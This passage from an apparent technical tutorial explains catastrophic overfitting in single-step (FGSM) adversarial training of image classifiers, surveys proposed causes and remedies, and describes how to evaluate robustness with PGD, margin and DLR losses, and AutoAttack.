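The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy that Vivek and Babu saw late in training can open within a single epoch (one pass through the training data). A network that has gained robustness for twenty epochs loses nearly all of it, while its accuracy against the training attack jumps. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this collapse catastrophic overfitting in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, although their main finding was that single-step training can work.

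### Why anyone trains with one step

FGSM training is attractive because it adds only one gradient computation to each weight update. When Wong and colleagues ran Mądry and colleagues' code for seven-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 on a single consumer graphics card, it took about 83 hours.

Their single-step alternative does the following for each batch:

1. Draw a random starting perturbation δ, with every value uniform between −ε and ε.
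2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ once, and change every value of δ by a step size α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Clip every value of δ to between −ε and ε.
4. Update the weights to lower the loss at x + δ.

Tramèr and colleagues' R+FGSM also began with a random step, but both that step and the gradient step were smaller. Wong and colleagues trained MNIST networks with R+FGSM and with their own version, using a budget of 0.3 and ten random seeds for each. Networks trained with R+FGSM had an average PGD accuracy of 34.6% with a standard deviation of 36 points, so the outcome depended heavily on the seed. Those trained with Wong and colleagues' version averaged 86.2% with a standard deviation of 0.75 points.

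The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, measured using 50-step PGD with ten restarts. "Stopped early" means they ended training when a quick PGD check showed a collapse.

| Training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 8/255 | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| FGSM, starting from the previous batch's perturbations | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 |
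| FGSM, random start | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| The same, stopped early | 16/255 | 70.93% | 40.38% | 8.8 |
| PGD, seven steps | not given | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

The FGSM runs lasted 30 epochs. In a separate experiment, Wong and colleagues looked for the shortest run that reached 45% accuracy against PGD, and FGSM with a random start needed 15 epochs and 6.3 minutes. Most of the reduction from 83 hours came from using a different network, doing much of the arithmetic at half precision, and raising and then lowering the learning rate (the size of each weight update) over a short run. With the same techniques, seven-step PGD training reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, so using FGSM instead of PGD made training about 2.8 times faster.

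Wong and colleagues confirmed the robustness exactly for small MNIST networks at a budget of 0.1, where a verifier can compute the true robust accuracy. It was 96.8% after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. One-step training can therefore work, but a one-step test would not have confirmed that it had, because FGSM accuracy is high after successful training and even higher after a collapse. Wong and colleagues needed the verifier and the 50-step attack to distinguish the two.

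### The collapse in numbers

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked a CIFAR-10 network during plain FGSM training at 8/255. The network collapsed around epoch 23.

| Measured on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PGD accuracy | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM accuracy | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Gradient alignment measures how much the gradient's direction changes within the perturbation ball. For an image x and a random point x + η in its ball, it is

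cos(∇_x L(θ, x, y), ∇_x L(θ, x + η, y)),

averaged over images and random points. If the loss is linear throughout the ball, the two gradients are identical and the alignment is 1. An alignment near zero means that they are almost perpendicular, so the gradient at the image says little about the slope elsewhere in the ball.

Until the collapse, the average loss under PGD never exceeded 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. FGSM solved the inner maximisation almost as well as PGD, which is why the early epochs produced real robustness. Networks start training with well-aligned gradients. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured an alignment of 0.85 in their untrained network. They also proved that the alignment is at least 0.5 in a one-layer network with random weights, in the limit of many filters and image patches.

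Catastrophic overfitting differs from robust overfitting, a slower decline that also affects PGD training. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) gives an example of robust overfitting in which accuracy under attack fell from 47.8% at the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) to 42.5% at the end of training. In such cases the network keeps improving on attacked training images while getting worse on attacked test images, whereas in catastrophic overfitting PGD accuracy falls to zero on the training images too.

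### A collapse caused by one filter

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network small enough to inspect, with a single layer of four convolutional filters. Each filter has a 3 by 3 grid of weights for each colour channel and slides across the image, computing a weighted sum at every position. With FGSM training at 10/255, the network collapsed around epoch 6.

One of the filters had turned into a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that compares each pixel with its neighbours. A simple version has a weight of 4 in the centre and −1 on the four adjacent pixels. On a grey patch where every pixel is 100, its output is 400 − 400 = 0. If an attacker raises the centre by 10 levels and lowers the four neighbours by 10, the output becomes 440 − 360 = 80. The output of a filter that averages all nine pixels in the 3×3 patch would change by only about 3. The Laplace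 filter therefore greatly amplifies fine-grained changes that an attacker can make.

On clean images, this filter's outputs were mostly negative, so the ReLU units set most of them to zero, and those outputs contributed nothing to the gradient. Random noise within the budget made nearly half of the outputs positive, which added large terms to the gradient. FGSM computes its only gradient at the clean image, where most of the outputs of this filter, the one that matters most, are zero.

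When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set this filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deeper networks, so the example shows that a single filter can cause the collapse, but not that this is the usual cause.

### What a random start does

Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help by making the training examples more varied. From a zero start, FGSM changes every value by exactly ε (unless the slope is zero), so all the training examples are at corners of the ball, and the network may learn to resist only those. Consistent with this, the perturbations that PGD found after a collapse tended to lie further inside the ball.

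Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running ten-step PGD training with every perturbation pushed out to a corner. PGD accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for the normal version, so the network did not need examples from inside the ball. They argue that a random start helps mainly by making the perturbation shorter. If the step size is r times ε, the root-mean-square length of the final perturbation is

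ε√d · √(1/3 + r²/2 − r³/6),

where d is the number of pixel values. Plain FGSM perturbations have length ε√d. With r = 1.25, the step size that Wong and colleagues recommend, the second square root is 0.89, so a budget of 8/255 behaves like a plain FGSM step of about 7/255. With r = 2 it is exactly 1. The step is then long enough to carry every value to the edge of the ball from any starting point, and in Wong and colleagues' table this setting collapsed just as plain FGSM did.

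A shorter perturbation leaves less room for the loss to curve away from FGSM's straight-line approximation. If length is what matters, plain FGSM with a shorter step should do about as well as FGSM with a random start, and it did. With early stopping, plain FGSM reached 45.35% robust accuracy with a step of 7/255 and 36.35% with the full step of 8/255, while FGSM with a random start reached 45.60%.

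### Do random starts cure the problem?

Wong and colleagues' recipe worked in the settings they tested, which on CIFAR-10 meant a budget of 8/255 and short runs. It fails with larger budgets or longer runs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that a random start raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 PGD accuracy was 0%. In the 110-epoch runs that Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reported in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, plain FGSM training collapsed at epoch 20 and the version with random starts at epoch 74.

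Li, Jana and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, take a third position, arguing that random starts help a network recover from collapse. They tested a network every ten batches near the end of a successful 30-epoch run with random starts, and found that it had collapsed too, but had recovered within a few batches. Evaluations at the end of each epoch would have missed this. They suggest that a random start sometimes lands where the gradient is still informative, and that training on the resulting examples restores robustness. Such starts become rarer as gradient masking increases, especially at low learning rates. All 25 of their longer runs had a lasting collapse by epoch 70.

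To test whether recovery is what matters, Li and colleagues removed the random start and switched to PGD training for a few batches whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images dropped sharply. The network collapsed several times but always recovered. Restoring the random start made collapses much less frequent. This suggests that a random start can delay a collapse and help the network recover from one, but does neither reliably.

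There is an exception on ImageNet. At 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw training with random starts collapse after three epochs, while plain FGSM training did not collapse. They did not repeat the experiment with other seeds, so the difference may have been due to chance.

### Remedies that make FGSM a better attack

GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, penalises poor gradient alignment directly. It adds a term to the FGSM training loss:

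L(θ, x_FGSM, y) + λ · [1 − cos(∇_x L(θ, x, y), ∇_x L(θ, x + η, y))].

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty depends on the directions of the gradients, not their lengths, so training can't reduce it by shrinking them. In experiments, GradAlign prevented collapse at budgets up to 32/255 and in runs of up to 200 epochs.

The penalty made FGSM training about three times slower. Lowering it requires computing how the gradient itself changes with the weights, which means backpropagating through a backpropagation. Each update then takes about as long as six gradient computations, roughly the same as in adversarial training with five-step PGD, which removes much of the reason for using FGSM.

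However, *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later reported that GradAlign collapsed in all three runs at the larger budget of 16/255. The paper may have used different settings from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who made λ ten times as large at 16/255 as at 8/255. A λ that works at one budget can therefore be too weak at another.

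Jia and colleagues looked for a fix that needed less computation. Two-step PGD training did not collapse in their 110 epochs, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion did see it collapse at larger perturbation budgets. Jia and colleagues noticed that two-step PGD training amounts to FGSM training from a start that is already adversarial. To get such a start without computing another gradient, they reused perturbations from earlier in training. Their best version starts from a running total of each image's past gradient signs. It also penalises the network for giving different outputs at the start and end of the step. It did not collapse, and it scored 49.0% under AutoAttack. The main extra requirement is memory to store a perturbation for every training image.

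### Weights that drift where the loss is flat

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examines the network's weights, whereas most explanations concern the attack or the shape of the loss around an image. Pan repeated plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and saved the weights and their running average every 100 batches. After each batch, the average keeps 99.95% of its old value and takes 0.05% from the new weights, so it mostly reflects the last few thousand batches.

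Between two consecutive checkpoints, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights stayed at 44% to 46% PGD-10 accuracy throughout. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones and recomputed the training attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but the model lost 69% to 77% of its PGD-10 accuracy. Training follows the gradient of the training loss, which is so small along this line that it barely pushes the weights back.

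Three-step PGD with steps of 2/255 did not reveal the collapse. Accuracy against it rose to 86% while PGD-10 was succeeding against the same model. Three such steps can move a pixel value by at most 6/255 from where it starts, which may explain part of the difference, but Pan attributes the result to gradient masking. A multi-step attack with too few steps can therefore overestimate robustness as badly as FGSM does.

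To counter collapse, Pan resets the weights to their running average when PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value so far. In healthy runs, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while in the first bad epoch of every collapse it fell at least 9.6 points below. In one run, the 8-point threshold triggered a reset in time, and the final AutoAttack accuracy was 50.6%. With a 10-point threshold, the reset came an epoch later, when the average already included weights from the collapse, and the final accuracy was 7.9%.

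The full method also trains the network to give similar outputs on clean and attacked images. Over four runs, it averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as PGD training with averaged weights (50.49%), and took about half as long to train as standard PGD training. None of the four runs ended in collapse, while two of four runs without resets did. But resets occurred in only one of the four runs that allowed them, so there is little direct evidence that they help. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

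The theory also fits some networks better than others. Pan's argument that averaging cancels the drift assumes that the drift has no preferred direction. In plain FGSM training, where Pan made the main measurements, the drift does have a preferred direction and eventually moves the average too. With resetting, plain FGSM training ended at 38.3%, no better than keeping the best averaged weights from an ordinary run.

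### Perturbations that act as triggers

Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a pattern in the training data so that a network gives a chosen label whenever the pattern appears. In their account, FGSM perturbations come to contain a faint pattern for each class, which the network learns to recognise through a separate internal pathway. This would explain why a collapsed network can be more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones. The explanation resembles Kurakin and colleagues' idea of label leaking, but adds that the pattern is shared across a whole class.

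To test for such patterns, they kept a running average of each class's FGSM perturbations and added a term to the training loss that pushed new perturbations away from that average. At 16/255, training with random starts normally ended at 0% accuracy under 50-step PGD, but with the extra term it ended at 21.0%. This is good evidence that shared patterns contribute to the collapse, although the term could also help by making the perturbations more varied.

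After a collapse, the perturbations for different classes overlapped more than before, although strong class patterns should have separated them. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the class pattern is only a small part of each perturbation.

They borrowed two remedies from work on backdoors. The first was to train a collapsed network on clean images for an epoch, which restored its ability to learn robustness, but the collapse tended to return. The second was to penalise outlier weights, because collapsed networks had some weights far larger than the average in their layer. This prevented collapse in all three runs at 16/255 and gave a final accuracy of 22.7% under 50-step PGD and 15.7% under AutoAttack. Penalising all large weights did not work, and clipping the outliers helped only for a time.

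### Curvature and the size of the step

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, examine the shape of the loss again by varying the length of the FGSM step on a collapsed network trained at 8/255. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. It also dropped for a step of 6/255 in the opposite direction. The network had learned to classify examples correctly at about the fixed distance used in training, but it misclassified points between that distance and the clean input. The paper calls this epsilon overfitting.

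Catastrophic overfitting seems to require both a fixed distance and a direction chosen from a single gradient. In their corner experiment, Andriushchenko and Flammarion also gave every perturbation the maximum size, but they used ten steps of PGD to choose the corner, and the network stayed robust.

SORA, their training method, adapts the step to the curvature. Let s_0 be the slope along the attack direction at the start of a step of length α, and s_1 the slope at the end. If the loss is quadratic, the slope changes at a constant rate and reaches zero, where the loss peaks, at a distance of

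α / (1 − s_1/s_0).

For the one-dimensional loss δ − 2δ², on which FGSM overshot earlier, the slope is 1 at the start and −3 after a full step of 1. The formula gives 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, which is where the maximum lies. Training already computes both gradients, the first for the attack and the second while updating the weights, so the estimate adds almost no computation. The estimate isn't ready in time for the current batch, so SORA applies a running average of the slope ratio to the next one. SORA also replaces α in the formula with a fixed constant, caps the result at twice the budget, and gives each pixel value a random step between zero and that length.

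On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step length almost throughout, so the curvature estimate had little effect. It mattered much more on PathMNIST, a set of medical images on which many fast methods fail. SORA scored 35.5% under AutoAttack, while two recent single-step methods scored 1.9% each. Without the adaptive step, SORA's PGD-10 accuracy on these images fell from 45.6% to 17.2%.

### How far the explanations agree

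Pan's account is best at explaining why training doesn't correct the collapse, since the training loss barely changes, but it explains less about why the weights start moving in that direction. Zhao and colleagues propose that they do so because class patterns in the perturbations give the network an easier way to fit its training examples. These patterns also explain the unusually high FGSM accuracy. The second-order account explains why larger budgets and longer steps make a collapse more likely, and why a random start or a shorter step can delay one.

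These explanations are mostly compatible, but they differ on where in the network the damage lies. Zhao and colleagues trace it to a limited set of outlier weights, and the oversized Laplace filter in the four-filter network fits that explanation well. Pan found that the changes were spread widely across the network. Restoring the 20% of weight arrays that had changed most raised PGD-10 accuracy only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. A few outliers in many different layers could produce both results, but neither paper tests this.

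Wei and colleagues describe the collapse as a loss of features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Their score for how much a network relies on these features was 2.1 after catastrophic overfitting, compared with 9.0 at the end of PGD training that had suffered only the slower decline. These scores describe the collapsed network well, but they do not show that losing shared features caused the collapse.

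### Monitoring a training run

Training loss and FGSM accuracy both look good during a collapse, so models trained with a single-step attack need to be tested with a multi-step attack. The following procedure combines the checks from these papers.

1. **Set aside about 1,000 training images.** Keep the test set out of all decisions about when to stop or which weights to keep.
2. **Run PGD-10 on them after every epoch.** Use the full budget and a step size that lets the attack cross the ball. At 8/255 the ball is 16/255 wide, so ten steps of 2/255 are enough. This costs about a tenth as much as an epoch of FGSM training on 49,000 images. Record clean and FGSM accuracy as well.
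3. **Check more often if the run is long or the budget large.** Li and colleagues ran PGD on one held-out batch every 20 batches. Teymourian and colleagues' warning signal, PertAlign, is the cosine between the two gradients that training already computes. In their example it began to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated.
4. **Treat a sharp fall in PGD accuracy as a collapse.** For the check after each epoch, Pan's threshold of 8 points below the best value is a reasonable default at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues used a 10-point drop between checks.
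5. **Act at once.** Return to the last good checkpoint or the averaged weights, or switch to PGD training for about 20 batches, as Li and colleagues did. A network that they tested just after such a recovery scored 40.2% under PGD-10 and 39.4% under 50-step PGD with restarts, so its robustness had really returned.
6. **Keep the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on the held-out images,** and save the averaged weights as a second candidate. If the network uses batch normalisation, recompute its stored statistics before testing the averaged weights, which otherwise score no better than chance.

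Small batches make the check noisy. At 45% accuracy, the difference between two random batches of 128 images has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so a 10-point drop will occur by chance in roughly one comparison in twenty. Using the same images every time reduces the noise. With Li and colleagues' remedy, a false alarm slows training for only a few batches.

A sudden rise in FGSM or clean accuracy while PGD accuracy falls is a much stronger sign of catastrophic overfitting than a gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy. The gap alone is unreliable, since Pan saw gaps of 15 points in runs without catastrophic overfitting.

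The chosen checkpoint still needs a stronger test, because a masked network can pass PGD-10. One of Pan's collapsed networks scored 43.2% on the held-out images and 7.5% under AutoAttack. Another kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 59.2% on the held-out images, but scored only 25.6% on test images under 50-step PGD. Pan concludes that no check on held-out data could have caught the second case, but the comparison changed both the attack and the images, so a longer attack on the held-out images might have caught it. The network's clean accuracy might also have revealed the problem, since it was 92.6%, compared with about 80% for the healthy networks. Before accepting a checkpoint, it is worth running PGD with at least 50 steps and several restarts on the held-out images, and returning to an earlier checkpoint if accuracy falls far below the PGD-10 figure.

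## Running a strong standard test

A final test has to search harder than the PGD-10 checks used during training, and it needs attacks that fail for different reasons. PGD is a sensible first attack because the tester can adjust its settings and watch the effect. A fixed set of attacks can then provide results that are comparable across models.

### Before the first attack

The tester first writes down the threat model, such as an untargeted white-box attack with a budget of 8/255, so that nobody can later pick the budget that makes the model look most robust. Carlini and colleagues add that the attacks must run on the whole system, including any step that cleans the image before classification.

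The tester next records accuracy on the unaltered images, which is the upper limit for robust accuracy. This also shows how much the defence reduces accuracy on ordinary images. If attacks are rare and mistakes on ordinary images are serious, even a small reduction may be unacceptable. For a model that can refuse to answer, the tester also records how often it refuses clean images.

The number of images limits the precision of the measured accuracy. If a model's accuracy under attack is about 50%, a random sample of 1,000 images gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, and a sample of 10,000 gives 0.5 points.

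### Settings for PGD

PGD has four main settings, and a bad choice for any of them can make a fragile model look robust. The table gives reasonable starting points for a budget of 8/255.

| Setting | Starting point | Sign of a bad choice |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 100 | Doubling the number fools more images |
| Step size | 2/255 | The loss jumps up and down (too large), or is still climbing slowly at the end (too small) |
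| Restarts | 10 | The last few restarts still fool new images |
| Loss | Cross-entropy and a loss on the raw scores | Many gradient entries are exactly zero, or one loss fools many images that the other misses |

Carlini and colleagues found that white-box attacks with a perturbation limit of 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps if each step is one pixel level, although attacking one defence took a million. They see little reason to use fewer steps, since hardly any real attacker could run 100 but not 1,000. They check for convergence by doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the attack succeeds more often.

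A plateau in the loss shows only that PGD can't raise it further with that step size. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD for 1,000 steps on adversarially trained networks, with seven step sizes between ε/100 and 2ε. The loss levelled off after a few steps except at the smallest step sizes, which didn't reach a higher final loss. An attack that adapted its step size reached a higher loss than PGD did.

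In a comparison of the step sizes ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on dozens of defended models, the best choice varied by model, but ε/4 with momentum (each step keeps part of the previous step's movement) did best most often. A step of 2ε, the full width of the ε-ball, was much worse on most models. It was the best choice on some models with masked gradients, where PGD with such large steps works more like a random search, so it is worth trying at least one very large step size.

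Carlini and colleagues recommend at least ten random starts. If a single run has a 20% chance of finding an adversarial example for a vulnerable image, ten independent runs all miss with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%. Extra restarts add little on networks like those Mądry and colleagues studied, where runs from different starts reach similar losses. The tester needs more restarts if the final losses vary widely, and more steps if the loss is still rising at the last step.

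### How large scores hide the gradient

The loss needs more explanation, because the usual choice can fail completely. A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, z_i for each class i. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j).

Cross-entropy is −log p_y, where y is the true class, and its gradient with respect to the input is

∇L = −(1 − p_y)·∇z_y + Σ_(i≠y) p_i·∇z_i.

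When the network gives the true class nearly all the probability, 1 − p_y and every other p_i are close to zero, and so is the gradient. FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's sign under a max-norm limit, so a small gradient matters only if it rounds to zero, which leaves the sign with no direction. This can happen because most networks run in 32-bit arithmetic, where the smallest positive number is about 10^(−45) and anything much smaller becomes zero.

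A network can reach this state without any change to its predictions. Suppose the true class's raw score is 2 higher than the runner-up's, which gives the runner-up a probability of about 0.12. Multiplying every raw score by 100 keeps the classes in the same order but increases the lead to 200. The runner-up's probability falls to about 10^(−87), which the computer stores as zero.

### Defensive distillation

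Defensive distillation, a defence that Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed, had just this effect. It uses a constant T, called the temperature, and works in four steps:

1. Train a network, the teacher, with every raw score divided by T before the softmax.
2. Record the teacher's probabilities for each training image, again dividing by T.
3. Train a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities, still dividing by T.
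4. Use the second network without the division.

The designers hoped the softer labels would prevent the overfitting they thought caused adversarial examples. In their tests, the defence cut attack success from 95% to 0.5%. On MNIST, success fell from 91% at a distillation temperature (T) of 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found a simpler reason for these results. Training at T = 100 brings the scores to an ordinary size after they are divided by T, so the raw scores become about 100 times too large. The sum of the absolute values of a network's raw scores averaged 5.8 without distillation and 482 with it. Without the division, the gradient of cross-entropy almost always rounded to zero, which left FGSM and the older L-BFGS attack with no usable gradient.

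They replaced cross-entropy with a loss on the raw scores. For a target class t, it is

f(x′) = max(max_(i≠t) z_i − z_t, 0),

which falls to zero once no other class scores higher than t. Their attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus c·f(x′), and searches for a constant c just large enough for the attack to succeed. It fooled the distilled networks on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image they tried. With a random target class, the average max-norm change it needed on MNIST was 0.18, compared with 0.16 for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10 the figure rose from 0.013 to 0.023, which is still only about 6/255.

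Dividing the raw scores by T again made the L-BFGS attack work. FGSM still failed after the same change, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

They had chosen f by comparing seven losses on 1,000 MNIST examples. With random targets, cross-entropy needed perturbations with an average Euclidean length of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for f. Three losses that used the probabilities directly, without a logarithm, succeeded only 44% to 55% of the time.

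### Margin loss and difference of logits ratio

For an untargeted attack, the same idea gives the margin loss:

margin = max_(i≠y) z_i − z_y.

It is positive exactly when some wrong class has the highest score. Its gradient contains no probabilities, so it doesn't vanish when the scores are large. It does grow with them, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle cause trouble here too. They therefore divide by another difference between scores, which gives the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

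DLR = −(z_y − max_(i≠y) z_i) / (z_π1 − z_π3).

Here z_π1 is the highest score and z_π3 the third highest. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves the DLR unchanged. In this example the first of four classes is the true one:

| Raw scores | 1 − p_y in 32-bit arithmetic | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 7, 3, 1 | 0.12 | 7 − 9 = −2 | −(9 − 7)/(9 − 3) = −0.33 |
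| 900, 700, 300, 100 | 0 | 700 − 900 = −200 | −(900 − 700)/(900 − 300) = −0.33 |

The DLR also favours perturbations that promote a single rival class. Suppose a step changes the top three scores from 9, 7, 3 to 9, 8, 7. The margin loss rises from −2 to −1, which counts as progress, but the DLR falls from −0.33 to −0.5 because the third score is now close to the second. The two losses can therefore lead an attack to different points.

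One CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's tests shows how much the choice of loss can matter. It classified 81.30% of clean images correctly, and a PGD variant with cross-entropy loss reduced that only to 79.67%. The gradient of that loss was zero for almost every pixel value. With a targeted form of the DLR loss, accuracy fell to 41.16%.

Across 43 models, average accuracy under PGD with an adaptive step size was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. Switching from the best fixed step size to the adaptive one lowered these averages by only one or two points, so the choice of loss mattered more than the step size. On individual models, the margin loss left accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower.

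Cross-entropy is still worth including. A model with random elements may give different labels to the same image, so a perturbation that barely crosses the decision boundary often fails on the next attempt. An attack that raises cross-entropy keeps lowering the true class's probability even after the label has changed.

### Choosing different attacks

In 2019 Carlini and colleagues published a checklist of errors that had led earlier evaluations to overestimate robustness. They advise against using FGSM as the only attack, because it was designed to demonstrate linearity and many worthless defences resist it almost perfectly. They also warn against testing only with the attack used in training, even if it is the strongest one known.

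Adding attacks helps only if they work differently, so running both PGD and the basic iterative method, for example, adds little. The checklist recommends at least one attack that uses no gradients and one that uses only the model's predicted label, as well as both targeted and untargeted attacks. Many untargeted attacks lower the true class's score, while targeted ones raise the score of a particular wrong class, and either can succeed where the other fails. The published results should include every setting and how the tester chose it.

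Carlini and colleagues warn that the items on their checklist are "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect some completely ineffective defences to pass every item, and adversarial training with PGD, one of the strongest defences at the time, did not satisfy them all. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the advice sometimes overestimated robustness. They attributed this to the lack of a test that works without tuning for each new defence, and designed AutoAttack to be one.

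### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack's first two parts are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its step size automatically. APGD starts with a step of 2ε so that it can explore the whole ball. It reviews its progress at set points, which in a 100-step run come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each review, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss, or if the step size did not change at the last review and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it returns to the best point so far to search more finely around it. Each move combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous movement.

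The first part runs APGD once on cross-entropy for 100 steps. The second runs it nine times for 100 steps, each time aiming at one of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. For a target t, its loss is

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2).

Targeted attacks, which aim at particular classes, reduced accuracy more than untargeted DLR on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet, by up to 12.5 percentage points. Part of the difference may come from the targeted attacks' extra computation, since the untargeted version had only five restarts.

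The third part, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label and succeeds if that perturbation fits within the budget. It treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as flat, moves towards it, and repeats from the new point. AutoAttack runs it for 100 steps on each of nine target classes. FAB still depends on gradients, but Croce and Hein found that it often works on models where gradient masking makes PGD fail.

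Square Attack, the fourth part, uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes, keeps those that move the scores in the right direction, and stops after 5,000 queries. It is usually weaker than the others on a smooth model, but it may be the only one that works when the gradients are useless.

The extra attacks in AutoAttack can find many failures that a long PGD test misses. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained with a modified FGSM had 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

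### Re-testing published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers, all of them deterministic, meaning that they always give the same output for the same input. All but one scored lower than the original papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight of those. The remaining model scored 0.03 points higher than its designers had reported after testing it using PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts.

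Nine further tests covered models with random elements. The attack averaged 20 gradient computations at every step to make the gradient less noisy. Accuracy was lower than reported in all nine tests, and more than 10 points lower in seven of them.

The table shows seven of the deterministic models. Each figure is a model's accuracy under the attack. The first six models are for CIFAR-10, with budgets of 8/255 or 0.031, and the last is for MNIST, with a budget of 0.3.

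| Defence | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| FGSM training, random start | 46.06% | 45.90% | 43.22% | 43.74% | 53.32% | 43.21% |
| Curvature penalty | 36.3% | 36.65% | 33.70% | 34.08% | 43.46% | 33.70% |
| Level-set training | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
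| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| New training loss, no adversarial training | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Manifold mapping | 64.25% | 30.50% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The first three defences in the table are by Mądry, Wong and Moosavi-Dezfooli and their colleagues. AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of these defences by only about three points, so adversarial training and low curvature gave real robustness, though slightly less than the PGD results had indicated. The last two defences in the table gave none.

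The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the strongest activations in each layer, so its output can change abruptly as the input changes. FAB failed on every image the network had classified correctly, but Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 20.44%. The combined AutoAttack score of 18.50% still overestimated the network's robustness. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

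Targeted DLR was the most reliable of the four attacks. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported on 45 of the 49 models, and was always less than 12 points behind the best attack. The others trailed the best attack by as much as 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for cross-entropy. On MNIST, however, Square Attack was usually the strongest, and it gave a lower robust accuracy than reported on all nine models.

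### Combining the results

Since an image counts as broken if at least one attack fools it, the tester needs to record which images each attack fooled. For one CIFAR-10 defence in the re-test, the best single attack lowered accuracy to 31.19%, but the four attacks together lowered it to 29.35%. The count should also include images fooled by the PGD runs from the earlier stage.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a combined score of this kind for FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, and an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's. It lists AutoAttack's result separately. Three of the four combined attacks, FGSM and the two versions of PGD, are closely related, so AutoAttack provides most of the variety.

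Counting image by image also prevents an unfair comparison between defences. One defence may do better under a weak attack and another under a strong one, which can make them seem equally good. Comparing their worst cases over the same set of attacks shows which did better in the test. For an older defence, the right figure to use is the lowest accuracy anyone has found. If its designers claimed 99% and a later attack reduced that to 80%, the comparison should use 80%.

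### Accuracy at different budgets

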